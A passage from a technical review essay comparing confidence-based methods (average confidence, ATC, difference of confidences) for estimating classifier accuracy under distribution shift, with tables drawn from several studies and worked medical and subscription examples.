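Kivimäki and colleagues found the same problem in a more realistic simulation. They drew confidences from a mixture of high, middling and low values, then made each prediction correct with a probability equal to its confidence. The shift reduced the share of high values from 90% to 80%, which lowered the accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. They moved from the original mixture to the shifted one in steps of 5%, with 1,000 batches of 100 and 1,000 of 500 at each step. AC's errors averaged about zero throughout, while ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy as the shift grew. The published settings imply a threshold of about 0.80, which gives an ATC estimate of about 80.6% at the end of the shift, roughly 3 points too low.

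AC was also less noisy, because ATC turns each confidence into a 0 or a 1, which gives the largest variance possible for a given mean. With the evenly spread source confidences above and a batch of 100, AC's estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points and ATC's has 4.3. This matters little on a typical benchmark with tens of thousands of images, but it matters more for a hospital that checks its classifier every week and may have only a few hundred.

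### When calibration doesn't survive the shift

The argument for ATC is that deep networks calibrated on source data seldom stay calibrated after a shift. In the second row of the table, the target confidences run from 0.50 to 0.75. If the images are instead unfamiliar and the network is overconfident on them by 12.5 points, the true accuracy is 50%, so ATC is exactly right and AC is 12.5 points too high. The confidences are the same as before, so the hospital can't tell from them which estimate to believe.

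The 2022 experiments suggest that real image classifiers are often closer to this second case. AC's estimates were much less accurate than ATC's on most of those datasets, even after temperature scaling on source data.

Kivimäki and colleagues answer that other classifiers and other calibration methods might hold up better. They wrongly describe the best-known evidence that calibration breaks down, the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, as limited to image classifiers and temperature scaling. That comparison also included networks that classify text and predict clicks on ads, as well as several other methods, such as ensembles. Kivimäki and colleagues have better support in the 2021 comparison by Guillory and colleagues, where AC did about as well as difference of confidences for networks trained on heavily altered images, a kind of training known to improve calibration. But this shows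 only that calibration might survive, and in Kivimäki and colleagues' own experiments calibration error rose slowly and steadily as the shift grew.

Calibration can also fail on new data even when the correct labels don't change, because it only describes average accuracy at each confidence level. Suppose the X-rays with confidence 0.8 are an equal mix of easy ones, which the classifier gets right 95% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 65% of the time. The classifier is calibrated at 0.8 on this mix, but if the new hospital has only the hard ones, its accuracy at confidence 0.8 is 65%. Calibration holds under every covariate shift only if the confidence matches the chance of being right for each individual input, which is much more than temperature scaling or any similar correction can ensure.

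### Seven classifiers on synthetic data

For their main comparison, Kivimäki and colleagues generated data with two features and two classes, so that they could change the inputs without changing the probability of each label given an input. In one scenario this probability depended on the distance from a straight line, and in the other on the distance from a circle. Some points were easy to classify, and others were hard because their labels were close to random. To create the shift, they raised the share of hard points from 20% in training to 40%, 50% and 60%.

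They trained seven common classifiers, none of them neural networks, on 100,000 points each. They used another 25,000 points for calibration and 25,000 more to set up the estimators. At each level of shift, they drew 1,000 batches of 500 points and compared each estimate with the classifier's actual accuracy on that batch.

They calibrated with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from the classifier's output to the observed frequency of the label. AC and difference of confidences (DoC) use the calibrated confidence, while ATC uses the uncalibrated confidence. The table gives the MAE in percentage points at the largest shift.

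| Classifier | AC, line | DoC, line | ATC, line | AC, circle | DoC, circle | ATC, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 26.8 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 28.2 |
| Nearest neighbors | 2.6 | 2.9 | 28.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Support vector machine | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Random forest | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
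| XGBoost | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| LightGBM | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

An error of about 1 point is close to the best possible here, because accuracy varies by chance from one batch of 500 to the next. Even someone who knew the long-run accuracy exactly would miss the batch accuracy by about a point on average.

In the straight-line scenario, ATC did worse than assuming that accuracy had not changed. Logistic regression's accuracy fell by only 3 points, from 91.7% to 88.7%, while ATC's average error was 6.4 points. Kivimäki and colleagues hold that a usable estimator's error should at least be smaller than the change it is supposed to detect.

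The nearest-neighbor results reflect tied scores more than shift. This classifier's confidence is the share of an input's neighbors that vote for the winning class, so it can take only a few values, and ATC was already off by 22.4 points with no shift. Isotonic regression can also create ties, because it gives every prediction on one step the same confidence. For logistic regression in the circle scenario, calibrating first raised ATC's error with no shift from 2.0 to 64.6 points. The paper's average for calibrated ATC in this scenario, 12.6 points against 4.2 for AC, includes that figure, which makes ATC look worse than it needs to. But ties don't fully explain ATC's larger errors. Without the nearest-neighbor results, the average error over all levels of shift in the straight-line scenario was still about 3.4 points for uncalibrated ATC, compared with 1.2 for calibrated AC.

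Random forests are the exception in ATC's favor. In the straight-line scenario, they also had the highest calibration error at the largest shift, 3.0 points even after isotonic regression, as one would expect from the argument for ATC.

I think the design gives AC an important advantage. With only two features and plenty of data, most of the classifiers came close to the best possible decision rule, so their calibrated confidence was probably close to the true chance of being right at each point. Confidence that is calibrated in this way stays calibrated under a covariate shift. Logistic regression and naive Bayes were too simple to learn the circle. Isotonic regression calibrated them almost perfectly on source data, but AC was off by as much as 27 points after the shift. A deep network classifying unfamiliar photographs may be more like these two than like the five that succeeded.

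DoC can beat AC even when a classifier's overconfidence shrinks under the shift. If the classifier is overconfident by 5 points on the source and 3 on the target, AC is off by 3 points and DoC by only 2. Kivimäki and colleagues also write that DoC can beat AC only if the overconfidence or underconfidence gets worse, which isn't quite right. They are right that DoC does worse than AC when an underconfident classifier becomes overconfident, since it then corrects in the wrong direction.

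### Calibration error as a limit on the error

Kivimäki and colleagues found that AC's error rose and fell with the calibration error on the target, across all classifiers and levels of shift. With calibrated confidence, the correlation was 0.98 in the straight-line scenario and 0.99 in the circle scenario. For ATC, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.61.

Part of it is arithmetic, because AC's error can never exceed the calibration error on the same data. Calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions. AC's error averages the same gaps with their signs kept, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. At the largest shift in the circle scenario, logistic regression had a calibration error of 27.2 points, and AC was off by 26.8.

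This limit is an advantage over ATC, which can be off by 12.5 points or more even when the calibration error is zero. It also means that keeping classifiers better calibrated under shift would directly improve AC. But it doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular estimate, because measuring calibration error on the target data requires labels.

### From accuracy to recall, and to real tables

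If 5% of patients are sick, a classifier that calls every patient healthy is 95% accurate, even though it misses every sick patient. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, therefore extended the averaging approach to measures other than accuracy for two-class problems. They use the calibrated probability of the positive class, here pneumonia. The sum of that probability over the positive predictions is the expected number of true positives, and the sum over the negative predictions is the expected number of missed cases.

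If a classifier makes 200 positive predictions with a mean pneumonia probability of 0.8, and 800 negative ones with a mean of 0.05, the expected counts are 160 true positives, 40 false positives, 40 missed cases and 760 true negatives. The estimated accuracy is 92%, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) is 80%, and recall is 160 of the 200 expected cases, or 80%. The method also gives a full probability distribution for each measure, and therefore an interval. The original ATC estimates only accuracy, but in 2022 Li and colleagues adapted it to estimate the Dice score, which for two classes is the same as F1. The 2025 paper's claim to present the first confidence-based method for estimating anything other than accuracy does not account for this earlier work.

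Kivimäki and colleagues didn't test ATC this time, but they switched to real data, which gives a better idea of how often models stay calibrated when the data shifts. They trained XGBoost on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data such as survey answers and hospital records, and used batches of 500. The table gives their results for accuracy on the shifted data, in percentage points.

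| Dataset | Fall in accuracy from source to target | AC's error on the target | Calibration error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments (students' answers) | 35.6 | 31.6 | 31.9 |
| College Scorecard | 7.8 | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| Hypertension | 6.6 | 6.2 | 14.8 |
| Diabetes | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Hospital readmission | 4.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Food stamps | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Income | 1.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
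| Unemployment | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The paper calls the AC figures mean absolute errors, but a value like 0.05 points is far too small for batches of 500, where chance alone causes errors of around one point. The figures must be averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, so they measure bias.

Kivimäki and colleagues correctly conclude that the errors are small where the calibration error is small, but I find the comparison with the first column less encouraging. On four of the eight datasets, AC's bias was more than 80% as large as the fall in accuracy, so AC was hardly better than reporting the source accuracy. All four classifiers had been reasonably well calibrated on the source, with calibration errors of at most 1.2 points. AC clearly succeeded on College Scorecard, though some of its accuracy there came from gaps that canceled each other.

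These failures don't show that ATC would have done better. In their 2024 paper, the researchers had rejected TableShift because all of its datasets contain concept shift, which ATC can't account for either.

### A direct comparison on small batches

Moreo also turned the proofs linking calibration, class proportions and accuracy into practical methods and tested them. One method takes an estimator of class proportions that averages probabilities and converts it into an accuracy estimator. The result is identical to AC with the classifier's original confidence, though Moreo doesn't point this out. The experiments therefore compare AC and ATC on deep networks with batches of 250.

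The task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. Moreo adapted three pre-trained language models to one of three collections (IMDb film reviews, short Rotten Tomatoes reviews by critics, and Yelp reviews of businesses) and tested them on mixtures of reviews that shifted in steps from that collection to another. The table averages the published errors over the six pairs of collections, in percentage points.

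| Language model | AC | DoC, regression | ATC | Source accuracy, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| DistilBERT | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| RoBERTa | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

AC had a lower error than ATC in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and collections, but some large errors with BERT made its overall average error slightly higher, at 4.2 points against 3.8. Moreo found no statistically significant difference between AC, DoC and ATC. In half of the combinations, ATC's estimate was less accurate than simply using the source accuracy, mostly because the accuracy had barely changed and ATC added noise.

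Moreo's results also bear on whether accuracy estimation can be reduced to calibration. Two of the calibration methods Moreo tested, CPCS and TransCal, are designed for covariate shift. Averaging the confidence after applying them gave mean errors of about 7.6 and 10 points, much worse than averaging the original confidence. Moreo applied them separately to the positive and negative predictions, as the conversion requires, and they may work better on all predictions together. Still, no ready-made method yet provides the better calibration that AC needs.

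In a second set of experiments, Moreo varied the class proportions of ten tabular datasets at random, from no positive cases to all positive. These experiments didn't include AC. ATC had the third-best average rank of eleven methods, behind DoC and LEAP, which assumes label shift and solves equations for the table of right and wrong predictions. ATC did especially badly with nearest-neighbor classifiers, with an average error of 12.9 points against 3.5 for DoC. Those classifiers used ten neighbors, so ties are again the likely reason.

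### Faults in the data

The shifts so far have been changes in the patients, reviews or images themselves. A deployed classifier's inputs can also change because something broke before they reached it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when both occur together. The paper doesn't test ATC, but its main example applies to that method.

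A music service might predict which subscribers will cancel partly from how much they listen. If subscribers really listen less, more of them will cancel. If a database fault replaces active subscribers' listening figures with zeros, the recorded data can look the same, but those subscribers are no more likely to cancel than before. A classifier might still confidently predict that they will. Because the classifier's confidences are the same in both situations, each method, AC or ATC, would give the same accuracy estimate for both, and that estimate can't be right in both. The fault looks like concept shift to anyone who has only the recorded data, even though the link between real listening and canceling hasn't changed.

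Leest and colleagues show that a method's estimates can be far off when it assumes the wrong cause. They estimated the F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, after each kind of change. Importance re-weighting, which assumes that the population changed, was off by 0.01 when that was true and by 0.16 when the cause was a fault. A method that uses optimal transport to carry source labels over to the target was instead more accurate for the fault, with an error of 0.05, than for the change in behavior, with an error of 0.41. Assuming no change in F1 gave errors of 0.09 and 0.12.

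Their solution is to recreate the fault on labeled source data. If the system's logs show that a field is now missing for 60% of users, they delete it for 60% of the source examples, fill the gaps the way the live system does, and run the classifier again. They then re-weight the examples to match the current population, using only fields that the fault didn't affect, and measure accuracy against the known labels. On twelve TableShift datasets with simulated missing values, the resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for re-weighting alone and 3.4 for the unchanged source accuracy. The method works only for faults that someone has noticed and can reproduce. In tests with four simultaneous faults, the errors grew as more of the faults went unidentified.

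Someone using ATC could apply the first step by setting the threshold on source data with the same fault, so that the threshold reflects how the classifier's confidence behaves when the field is missing. Leest and colleagues didn't try this, and ATC would still depend on false alarms and missed errors staying balanced as the population changes.
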